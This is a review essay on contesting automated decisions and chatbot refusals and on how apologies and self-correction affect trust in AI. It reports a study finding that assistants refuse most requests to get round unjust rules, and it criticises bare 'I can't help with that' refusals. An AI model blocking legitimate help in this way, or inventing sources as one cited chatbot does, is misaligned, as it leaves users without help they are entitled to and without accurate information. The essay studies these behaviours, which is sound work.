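*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on social media moderation. None of the appeal designs improved people's ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions were, or of how much control they felt. If voice and correctability matter, people should have found the decisions fairer when they could appeal.

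Later experiments have produced results more favourable to appeals. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a description of an automated loan-approval process. The researchers varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

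Yurrita and colleagues found that the right to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and that explanations made people feel fairly informed. Both judgements contributed to how fair the process seemed overall. They found no evidence that human oversight or higher stakes changed either judgement. Even with a right to contest, people could still rate their say in the process and their influence over the outcome as low. The chance to appeal can therefore make the process seem fairer overall without making people feel heard.

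Wang and colleagues investigated why people want appeals. They gave each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary AI hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

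| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
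| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value people put on an appeal hardly changed between the lowest and highest error rates in the study. By the statistical standard the researchers had set in advance, the data ruled out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. Among 100 qualified applicants, a perfect appeal process could overturn 10 wrongful rejections at the lowest rate and 30 at the highest, so people who wanted appeals only to correct mistakes should have valued them more at the highest rate.

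Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with people valuing fair procedures partly for their own sake. But they acknowledge that people may doubt whether an appeal would work in a system that makes so many mistakes. Such doubts could cancel out the greater need for appeals. Also, every system people could choose made some errors, so an appeal had some practical use even at the lowest error rate.

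These results may be compatible with Vaccaro's. Wang's job seekers chose between systems before any system had made a decision, and Yurrita's participants judged a described process, while Vaccaro's participants wrote appeals after a decision had gone against someone. People may prefer a system that allows appeals and still find a particular decision unfair after appealing it. The studies also differ in subject, so this explanation needs a direct test. None of them involved a chatbot refusing a request.

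### Why an appeal may fail

Many people object to more than the individual decision. Vaccaro's participants also challenged the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. Reviewing one post can't resolve those objections. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software suspended Native American users because it flagged surnames such as Brown Eyes as fake. Many users appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software kept making the same mistake. Facebook changed the process only after the community took the story to the press.

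The same researchers held nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation has often harmed. Their suggestions included better communication, more compassion, and having people like themselves represented in decisions. Such representation would go further than an appeal because it would give users some influence over the rules.

It is also hard to appeal a decision without knowing the reason for it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and a reason can be part of that information. If the assistant tells the daughter that it doesn't explain how to enter accounts without the owner's permission, she can reply that the owner has died. If it says only "I can't help with that", she doesn't know what objection to answer.

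People may also doubt that anyone will review the decision properly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends prompt and impartial reconsideration by a separate unit within the company, then by an outside body if necessary. Actual appeals can fall far short of this. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied users who had lost content or accounts and found gaps in the platforms' automated appeals that left room for discrimination. Asking a chatbot to reconsider is also a weak form of review, because the same model usually answers under the same instructions. If it changes its answer, it may be correcting a mistake or merely responding to pressure.

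In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that people prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Such people may judge an appeal process mostly by whether it gives them what they asked for.

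In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of group decisions on proposals, one participant accepted the process when a proposal passed but questioned its legitimacy when one failed. Another wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Several rejected the explanation that a majority had voted that way, because it didn't tell them why. Similarly, an AI assistant that says "That's against my guidelines" doesn't tell the user why the guidelines rule out the request.

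### Is a refused request like a removed post?

The evidence from moderation and hiring applies to chatbots only if the situations are similar enough. A removed post and a refused request both involve a rule that the user didn't write and often can't see. But a moderator takes down something the user has already made, while an assistant declines to make something. Jhaver found that people who had spent longer writing a post considered its removal less fair. One autistic woman who had worked hard on a question asking a disability community for advice was sad that nobody would see it. Most refused requests take only a few seconds to write, so people may resent the refusal less and be less interested in an appeal.

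The stakes can still be high. People who confide in an assistant may feel judged, and someone with a sick dog needs an answer within minutes. A two-day appeal would be useless to the dog's owner, who will reword the question or ring a vet. In an urgent case, a good referral may help more than a right to appeal.

Moderation often happens in public, while AI assistants usually refuse requests in private. Privacy may spare users some embarrassment, but it also makes unfair treatment harder to detect. Reddit users could point to similar posts that moderators had left up, whereas ChatGPT users can't see what the assistant told others who asked the same question. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that public explanations also shaped the behaviour of other users who saw them. Only the person who asked sees the explanation for a private refusal, so it has to be useful to them.

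Chatbot users can also go elsewhere more easily than Reddit users. Someone who loses access to a Reddit community loses its members' attention, which another site may not replace. A user refused by one assistant can ask another, as El Touny did with the article that Copilot wouldn't summarise. This probably makes appeals less important for everyday requests. They matter more when an employer allows only one assistant, the user has paid for a particular service, or every major assistant applies a similar rule. Wang and colleagues also call for research on people who can't simply take their application elsewhere.

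### When the rule itself is unfair

A fair procedure can still enforce a bad rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether assistants consider whether a rule is bad when someone asks for help getting round it. They define "blind refusal" as declining such requests regardless of whether the rule deserves obedience. Their examples include a housing policy that discriminates against families and a workplace rule that an employer has changed retroactively.

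The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,290 requests. Some concerned rules that were just, for comparison. In the others, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority had no right to impose it, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Automated checks rejected cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the responses.

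| | Rule that doesn't deserve obedience | Just rule |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gave usable help with breaking it | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Assistant considered whether the rule deserved obedience | 57.5% | 4.5% |

The models helped more often when the rule was bad, but they still declined three quarters of these requests. In more than half of those refusals, they had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Dangerous knowledge explains only part of the caution, because the models still declined 60% of requests that required none.

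The GPT-5.4 versions helped with about 8% to 11% of requests to get round bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58%. Grok 4 also helped people break good rules a third of the time, so it was more permissive in general. Claude and Gemini models were the best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, but no model both helped often against bad rules and firmly refused to undermine good ones.

Pattison and colleagues counted every response that didn't help the user break the rule as a refusal, so the 75% figure can include responses that helped in another way. For example, an assistant that explained how a tenant could file a discrimination complaint would have counted as refusing, although its advice might have been safer and more useful than a way to deceive the landlord. The figure for how often models considered a rule's legitimacy is probably too high, since human reviewers found that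 GPT-5.4's ratings of the models were too generous on this point.

These results raise the question of legitimacy for two authorities, the landlord who made the rule and the assistant that treats it as binding. Some of the rules in the study were objectionable because the authority kept them opaque or allowed no appeal. An assistant that refuses without considering the tenant's objection repeats this problem. A review of the refusal would help only if the reviewer could consider whether the landlord's rule was fair.

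There is good reason for caution, however, because a real assistant hears only the user's side and can't check it, while Pattison's scenarios state the facts that make each rule unfair. A tenant may leave out the reason for a rule, and someone planning fraud can invent an unjust landlord. An assistant that decides which rules people should obey would also have more power over them, and might judge similar cases differently. Helping users challenge a rule openly avoids much of this problem, because a court, regulator or employer can then hear both sides.

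Pattison and colleagues studied models' responses, not users' reactions to them. Folger's findings suggest that a tenant might feel better treated by an assistant that takes their complaint seriously, even if it won't help them break the rule. But a tenant could also find it more galling to hear that the rule is unjust and then get no help.

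## Does admitting an error restore trust?

An assistant that gives a wrong answer has at least tried to help, but once users notice the mistake, they have reason to doubt its other answers too, as the student did after asking about 1900. Admitting the mistake corrects the wrong answer. Whether it also restores trust depends partly on how much trust users lost.

### What an error costs

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a significant loss.

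People may have reported no change in trust for different reasons. Some had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. About a third of the users had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had. Some people lost trust because the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One person who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

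Some users adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right. About half of users said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. These are self-reports, and some users who claimed to check everything also relied on summaries they hadn't checked.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, instead measured the effect of errors by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid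 at least that much paid the price and used the tool.

Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the success rate each group had seen.

| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance at that success rate |
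|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Bids fell only slightly as failures rose. Going from one failure to five cut the value of the chance by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents. People who saw a nearly faultless tool also bid far less than its record justified. This may be partly because they had to write their own prompts and doubted their skill at it, or because they disliked the risk of losing money.

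In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid an average of 23 cents after seeing the tool fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the easy failures to put people off more, because a tool that fails at simple tasks seems unpredictable. An elementary mistake like the one about 1900 may therefore reduce trust no more than a mistake on a difficult question. But the participants had only watched the tool fail at somebody else's task, and nobody apologised or explained.

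### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

How much an admission helps depends on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) asked people to judge an applicant for an accounting job who had allegedly filed an incorrect tax return for a client. The allegation was either that the applicant didn't know the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, or that the applicant had understated the client's income on purpose, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either apologised or denied responsibility. An apology restored trust better than a denial after the competence failure, but a denial worked better after the integrity failure.

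People draw different conclusions from a single lapse depending on whether it involves skill or honesty. Even a skilled accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of a lack of skill, and later successes can outweigh it. But people don't expect an honest accountant to commit fraud even once. A hundred honest returns won't outweigh one fraudulent return, because a dishonest accountant also files honest returns most of the time.

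Someone who apologizes admits guilt and suggests that they will do better. People can accept the admission and give weight to the good intention after a competence failure. But admitting an integrity failure confirms a lack of integrity, and people no longer believe that the person intends to do better.

However, Kim and colleagues also found that when later evidence showed the applicant was guilty, people trusted the applicant more after an apology than after a denial. Users can check many of an assistant's facts within minutes, so they are likely to find out if it falsely denies an error.

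It is often unclear which kind of failure an AI error is. The mistake about 1900 looks like a lack of competence. An invented reference is harder to classify, because the model probably had no intention to deceive, but a person who made up a journal article would be lying. Trust depends on how users interpret the error. For *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked people about several chatbot mistakes. One participant saw a great difference between mixing up a time zone and "making an entirely fictional article up".

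Users may also blame someone other than the assistant. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, 39% of participants described them as just code that cannot act, and 31% pointed to the humans who make or use them. Biased advice may make such people doubt the company's integrity, and an apology from its chatbot may do little to change that.

### Five ways to respond to an error

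Research on trust repair compares a handful of responses. The examples here are invented.

| Response | What happens after the student questions the answer about 1900 |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry, I got that wrong." |
| Explanation | "I applied the four-year rule and left out the exception for century years." |
| Denial | "I wasn't wrong. 1900 was a leap year in the Julian calendar." |
| Promise | "I won't make that mistake again." |
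| Demonstrated improvement | The student asks about 2100, and the assistant correctly answers that it won't be a leap year. |

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with robots. The results are hard to compare, partly because researchers often combine several responses in one message. The robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, apologises and makes a promise together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

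**Apology.** *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems and lists 12 components that an apology can have, including taking responsibility, showing awareness of the harm, explaining the cause and offering to put things right. An apology can comfort the person, reaffirm the standard that the offender broke, and give information about what happened. The information most helps users calibrate their trust. If the assistant says only "I'm sorry", the student learns that it no longer stands by its answer but gets no help in judging the next one.

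An apology may also repair one attitude but leave another damaged. Harland and colleagues cite an early robot study in which an apology made people like the robot again but did much less for their view of its intelligence. *When Robots Say No* describes a study by Sebo and colleagues in which an apology helped repair trust when people blamed a robot's error on a lack of competence. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings about human applicants.

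A detailed explanation of an error seems to restore trust better than a general acknowledgement, and adding an apology seems to help further, according to robot studies reviewed by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. Researchers disagree about where the explanation should place the blame. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots kept more trust when they took the blame, for example by mentioning a failure in their own speech module. But *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside circumstances worked best and admitting a failure of integrity worked worst.

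Kim and Song (2021) suggest a way to reconcile these results. In their experiment, a human-like agent regained more trust when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent regained more when it blamed its circumstances. It isn't obvious which group a chatbot belongs to. It talks in the first person, but two thirds of Ashktorab's participants stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions and consciousness. Whichever group it belongs to, a chatbot should give the real cause of an error, even if another explanation would win back more trust.

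**Denial** has the worst record. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, cites experiments in which an apology that accepted blame did better than a denial, and a denial sometimes did worse than no response. The student's assistant could defend itself with a true statement about the Julian calendar, but a student who plainly meant the ordinary calendar would probably find that evasive.

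In one robot study that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, a promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation did. In another, the robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than when it had not responded to its earlier failure. A chatbot may be unable to keep such a promise, because many models don't learn from a conversation and may make the same mistake with the next user.

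**Demonstrated improvement** avoids this problem because it gives people evidence. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission restored trust better than robots that asked first or didn't react. In another study, people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing.

Good conduct alone can restore some trust, though slowly. This is presumably why players in the firefighting game regained some trust even after hearing only "I'm busy". *When Robots Say No* cites a study in which trust rose a little at a time while a robot worked well and dropped by more after each mistake. With a chatbot, users also often can't tell whether its next answers are right, so they may not notice an improvement.

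### Which apology people prefer

The robot studies don't show what people want to hear from a chatbot. Ashktorab and colleagues tested this with 162 participants, who read three conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user called Alice pointed it out. In the first, the chatbot mixed up the time zone of a restaurant booking. In the second, Alice said she liked problem-solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have told a boy the same. In the third, the chatbot cited a journal article that didn't exist.

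The researchers wrote three apologies for each mistake:

- The **rote** apology was only "I'm sorry."
- The **explanatory** apology added a cause. After the invented article, the chatbot explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data and doesn't verify them in real time.
- The **empathic** apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm. After the invented article, it mentioned frustration, wasted time and doubts about academic honesty.

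The same correction followed each apology, and Alice accepted it with thanks. Participants saw the apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each pair, making 1,326 choices in all.

People preferred explanatory apologies overall, though the ranking depended on the mistake. The percentages the paper gives for people's reasons imply that participants chose the explanatory apology in about 60% of the pairs that included it, the empathic one in 49% and the rote one in 41%. These preferences are fairly mild, since choosing at random would give each apology 50%.

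| Mistake | Order of preference | Differences too large to put down to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Participants gave a reason for each choice. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, and 61% of those who chose a rote one liked that it was short and direct. The most common complaint about both longer kinds of apology was that they included unnecessary information.

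The explanation did badly after the biased advice. It attributed the suggestion to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants saw as an excuse. Bias is the closest of the three mistakes to a failure of integrity, so people may have wanted the chatbot to admit the wrong more than to explain it. But the explanation also repeated the stereotype about women and teaching. The study used only one conversation for each kind of mistake, so it can't show whether people dislike explanations of bias in general or disliked this one.

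Participants also disagreed about how serious the biased advice was. One thought it showed "pretty blatant sexism" in the programming, while another found Alice oversensitive. In their comments on this mistake, 40% of participants called it minor and 19% called it major. The same apology for bias may therefore seem excessive to some users and inadequate to others.

Participants showed no clear preference when the chatbot had invented an article, though they were less willing to trust its next answer after an invented article or biased advice than after a wrong booking time. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have little experience to guide their reaction to this kind of mistake, because a person caught inventing a source rarely apologises so freely. The explanation may also have been unwelcome, because a chatbot that cites articles without verifying them could invent another one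 at any time. Such an explanation could still be useful even if it lowers trust, since it gives users good reason to check the next reference.

Preferences also varied with personality. People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, and those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour were more likely to choose the explanatory one.

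The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether an apology restored trust. Every option contained an apology, so the experiment couldn't test whether any of them was better than a correction alone. Some participants found the replies too long, and Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that future studies include a version without an apology. The chatbot also corrected every mistake, which real assistants often fail to do.

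*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a chatbot can keep its credibility by correcting its own error. Participants saw the correction as a sign of honesty and the error as a good-faith mistake, but some still trusted the chatbot less than before.

### When the errors continue

An apology for a first mistake implies that the mistake was an exception, which is harder to believe after a second. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that failed repeatedly. According to *When Robots Say No*, none of these fully restored trust or people's belief in the robot's integrity. The failures may have been too close together for trust to recover between them.

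Tabatabaei and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a robot that seemed to recognize its own failures. At the University of Melbourne, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place pieces on a printed outline. The robot worked without errors in the first, third and fifth puzzles, and the researchers made it fail in the others. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

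Each participant saw the robot react to failure in three ways, in varying order. Sometimes it carried on without comment. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing. Sometimes it named the mistake, apologised and corrected it if there was anything to correct.

Participants' trust in the robot averaged 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the first puzzle, which had no errors, and 5.69 after the first failure. The second and third failures didn't reliably lower it further. When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged a problem than if it carried on without comment. A vague acknowledgement raised trust about as much as a precise one with a repair, though a study of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference.

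Participants' comments help explain why silence did so badly. One didn't know what to do next, and another found the robot less reliable when it seemed unaware of its mistake. The vague acknowledgement made one participant more sympathetic and willing to help, but another thought the robot should have found and fixed the mistake itself.

Acknowledging a freeze made no detectable difference to trust. Many participants had taken the pause for processing time, so calling it a failure may have alerted them to a problem they hadn't noticed. Tabatabaei and colleagues write that the acknowledgement lowered trust, but the difference was not reliable in their own tests. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, apologizing for a slow reply would achieve little, while ignoring an error the user can plainly see would damage trust.

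The researchers also compared 18 people who saw the same failure three times with 36 who saw three different ones. They thought varied failures might suggest a more general fault. Trust did not differ reliably between the groups. The varied group rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but not after the third, so the evidence for this idea is weak.

Acknowledging a mistake may help less than the experiment suggests. The robot always apologised when it acknowledged a mistake, so the benefit could come from the apology. Participants also knew in advance that the robot could detect some of its mistakes and would try to correct those it fully detected, which made silence look like a further failure. The trust questions covered only whether the robot seemed reliable, consistent, competent and skilled, so the ratings are weak evidence about integrity, which none of the responses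 in Esterwood and Robert's experiment fully repaired.

Trust may have held up better than in Esterwood and Robert's experiment because the robot made no mistakes on the puzzles between its failures, so it had a chance to show that it could still do the job. A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes among many good answers is in a similar position, but one that gets the same thing wrong three times in a row, apologising each time, is closer to Esterwood and Robert's robot.

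### Is an admitted error better than a bare refusal?

The student in the leap-year example got a wrong answer and an admission, while the dog owner got "I can't help with that." To find out which response damages trust more, researchers would have to randomly give people one or the other, from the same assistant and in reply to the same question. No such experiment seems to have been published.

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because its participants rated refusals and false answers in the same session and preferred the false answers. But the system never admitted that an answer was false, and participants learned only at the end that the researchers had deliberately included some hallucinations. People who are fairly content with an answer that may be wrong could feel differently when told that it was wrong.

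Nahar and colleagues also cite a study in which people found a system that withheld its predictions in uncertain cases as competent and trustworthy as one that always made a prediction. This suggests that declining to answer doesn't have to damage trust, but the study didn't include an admitted error either.

Comparing separate studies to fill the gap could mislead. In *When Robots Say No*, trust fell by 3.85 points on a 1-to-10 scale after the robot said "I'm busy", which is 43% of the scale's range. In the tangram experiment, trust fell by 0.97 points on a 1-to-7 scale after the first failure, or 16% of the range. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that a bare refusal reduces trust nearly three times as much as an error.

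That conclusion would be unsound, because the two studies differ in much more than the robot's behaviour:

- The firefighters needed help in an emergency, while the tangram players were solving a puzzle with no time limit.
- The firefighters rated their trust while the robot was still refusing to come. The tangram players gave their ratings after finishing the puzzle.
- The firefighters answered one general question about trust, and the tangram players answered four questions about performance.
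- The tangram players knew beforehand that the robot might make minor errors.
- The figure for errors combines cases in which the robot admitted its failure with cases in which it didn't.

Any of these could explain a large part of the gap. Converting both results to percentages puts them on the same scale but doesn't remove the other differences.

Even a single experiment would need careful design, because the student ends up with the right answer and the dog owner with none. If people rated the admitted error higher, they might only be glad to have an answer. Researchers could add a group whose assistant first refuses, then gives the correct answer when asked again. They could then give every group further advice, some of it wrong, and see who follows it and who checks it.

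## Does it matter who finds and corrects the error?

The chatbots in Ashktorab's experiment apologised only after Alice had pointed out their mistakes. An assistant could also catch its own mistake, or the user could learn of it from another source. Schegloff and colleagues distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it, which gives four main cases when an assistant makes an error.

| Who finds the error | Who fixes it | Example |
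|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | The assistant says that 1900 was a leap year. It then adds, "Correction: it wasn't, because 1900 isn't divisible by 400." |
| User | Assistant | The student asks, "Are you sure about 1900?" The assistant admits the mistake and gives the rule for century years. |
| User | User | The student writes, "It wasn't, because century years must be divisible by 400." The assistant agrees. |
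| Third party | Third party | The student reads on a website that 1900 wasn't a leap year. The assistant never mentions it again. |

An unprompted correction from the assistant requires no effort from the student and is some evidence that the assistant checks its answers, whereas a correction from a website shows only that the assistant was wrong.

### The same chatbot, an expert or a webpage

Sen and Lee, in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared an assistant correcting itself with two kinds of outside correction. They recruited 120 adults online to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed to be sociable. Drew asked about everyday topics such as favourite dishes, and said it liked Italian food. Then, during a conversation about health, it made a false claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in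 bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, and the small talk resumed.

One group got the correction from Drew, another from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry and the third from a webpage. Participants then rated their belief again and filled in a questionnaire about Drew. All the ratings used seven-point scales.

| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
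|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections changed participants' beliefs about equally, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. But participants trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself, by about 0.8 points or 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

Some participants who saw Drew correct itself thought it was not only honest but also learning from its mistakes. One concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". They were mistaken, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. In the other groups, some participants became suspicious of Drew's friendliness. One wrote that Drew had been "super friendly" to hide a wish to lie.

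The experiment can't show that the source of the correction made the difference, because Drew admitted its mistake only when it also made the correction. When the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the webpage, participants never learned whether Drew accepted it. Researchers could separate the effect of the source from the effect of the admission by adding a group in which Dr. Kerry finds the error and Drew then admits it. If Drew's ratings recovered in that group, an assistant could keep most of its credibility by responding well to other people's corrections. This would be useful to know because users often find the errors first.

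Correcting itself also gave Drew a chance to look competent, because the chatbot making the correction asked for the participant's reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited reflection. Participants rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59 when Dr. Kerry made the correction, nearly the same as they rated Drew's when Drew made it. People may credit whichever chatbot explains the facts to them, although Dr. Kerry's title probably helped too.

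### Did self-correction do no damage?

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that fixed the error without eroding Drew's credibility. Their data support only the weaker claim that self-correction left Drew with more credibility than outside correction did. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness only once, at the end, and Drew made an error in every group, so we don't know how much participants trusted Drew before the error.

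Drew's final trustworthiness score of 5.59 in the self-correction group could reflect a loss, no change or a gain, depending on how participants would have rated Drew before the false claim. If they would have given Drew 6.2, the score would have fallen by about 0.6 points with self-correction and 1.4 with outside correction. If they would have given 5.6, self-correction would have left the score unchanged, and if they would have given 5.0, Drew would have gained from making a mistake and fixing it. Some participants in the self-correction group said that their trust had not fully returned, so at least those participants trusted Drew less than before.

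In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of robots that help people with physical care, participants rated a bathing robot before it made errors, after the first errors and again later. Their ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell, then returned almost to the starting level even though the robot kept making mistakes. The researchers would have missed both the fall and the recovery if they had collected only one rating at the end.

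Sen and Lee's analysis also seems to leave out 18 of the 120 participants. They report the comparison of trustworthiness as F(2, 99), where the second number is the number of people analyzed minus the number of groups. With three groups, that number would be 117 if the analysis covered everyone, but 99 means it covered only 102 people. Other statistics in the paper suggest that there were 33 each in the self-correction and expert groups and 36 in the webpage group.

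The paper doesn't explain the gap, which matters because random assignment makes groups comparable only if people don't drop out for reasons related to their treatment. If participants annoyed by Drew's self-correction were more likely to leave, for example, self-correction would look better than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but the differences in trust were only moderately clear statistically, and 18 people is 15% of the sample.

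### Does it help to like the chatbot?

Drew made small talk because Sen and Lee wanted to know whether people who felt closer to the chatbot would respond more to a correction. In the self-correction group, those who had disclosed more about themselves to Drew changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the other two groups, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee infer that a social bond makes a correction more effective, but only if the correction comes from the chatbot the person has bonded with. They advise designers to have chatbots build rapport with users so that later corrections work better.

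The evidence for this advice is weak. Participants described their relationship with Drew after the correction, so a persuasive correction may have made them feel closer to Drew. The tests comparing the groups were also only just statistically significant. People liked Drew about equally in all three groups, but their beliefs changed no more on average when Drew gave the correction, so the bond didn't make corrections more effective overall.

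Sen and Lee report that four measures of the relationship together explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change within the self-correction group, but this figure makes the bond look much stronger than it was. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 15%. The paper's other statistics suggest that the researchers left the usual constant term out of their model. Without it, predicting the average change for everybody would already score about 75%. The usual calculation would give roughly 30% for the four measures, and even that estimate is uncertain because it is based on 33 people.

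### Corrected typos

Sen and Lee cite earlier work in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more human and more capable than agents that made no errors. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did include an error-free comparison, but the errors in its experiments were typing mistakes.

In one experiment, 518 people chatted with Angela, a simple program that asked them personal questions. For some of them, Angela wrote "helo" instead of "help" and "talking" instead of "taking", and corrected each typo in the next message. For others, it left the same typos uncorrected. On a seven-point scale of how human the agent seemed, Angela scored 4.07 with corrected typos, 3.50 with uncorrected ones and 3.45 with none, so typos made a difference only when Angela corrected them. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that a correction makes an agent seem attentive and concerned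 about how it comes across.

The effect was weaker when people were told the agent was an AI. In another experiment, 386 people watched an agent greet a customer. When the researchers didn't say what the agent was, a corrected typo raised its score from 3.14 to 4.97. When they described it as an AI chatbot, the score rose only from 2.53 to 3.25, which is still on the machine side of the scale.

A factual error gives people much more reason than a typo to doubt the next answer. Bluvstein and colleagues found that people didn't treat typos as evidence about the agent's general competence, but say it is unclear whether incorrect information would have the same effect. Corrected typos made the agent seem more helpful in some of the experiments (4.59 against 4.10 in the one with 386 people), but not reliably in the first live chat. The results therefore give Sen and Lee only limited support. They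 are also of little use to designers, since a language model doesn't type and a company would have to add the typos on purpose. Bluvstein and colleagues warn companies against using their findings to pass off chatbots as people.

### When an AI corrects a person

An AI can also correct someone else's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this by simulating an academic advising session. The 157 participants played a student choosing courses with a human adviser, and could not check the advice. In half of the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser at first missed the problem. The adviser then found it in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the choice, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

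Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though the mistake did them no harm. They rated the adviser lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, and were less willing to use the adviser again. The table shows this willingness on a seven-point scale.

| How the adviser worked | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
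| Asking the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| With automatic AI monitoring | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

Participants trusted the AI about as much when it had caught a mistake in the schedule as when there had been no mistake. Their trust in the adviser and the AI as a team fell slightly on two of three questions. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues think participants still held the adviser responsible because the adviser was the one dealing with them, but the researchers didn't ask participants who was responsible. Participants also had little basis for judging the AI, which was always right and gave no reasons.

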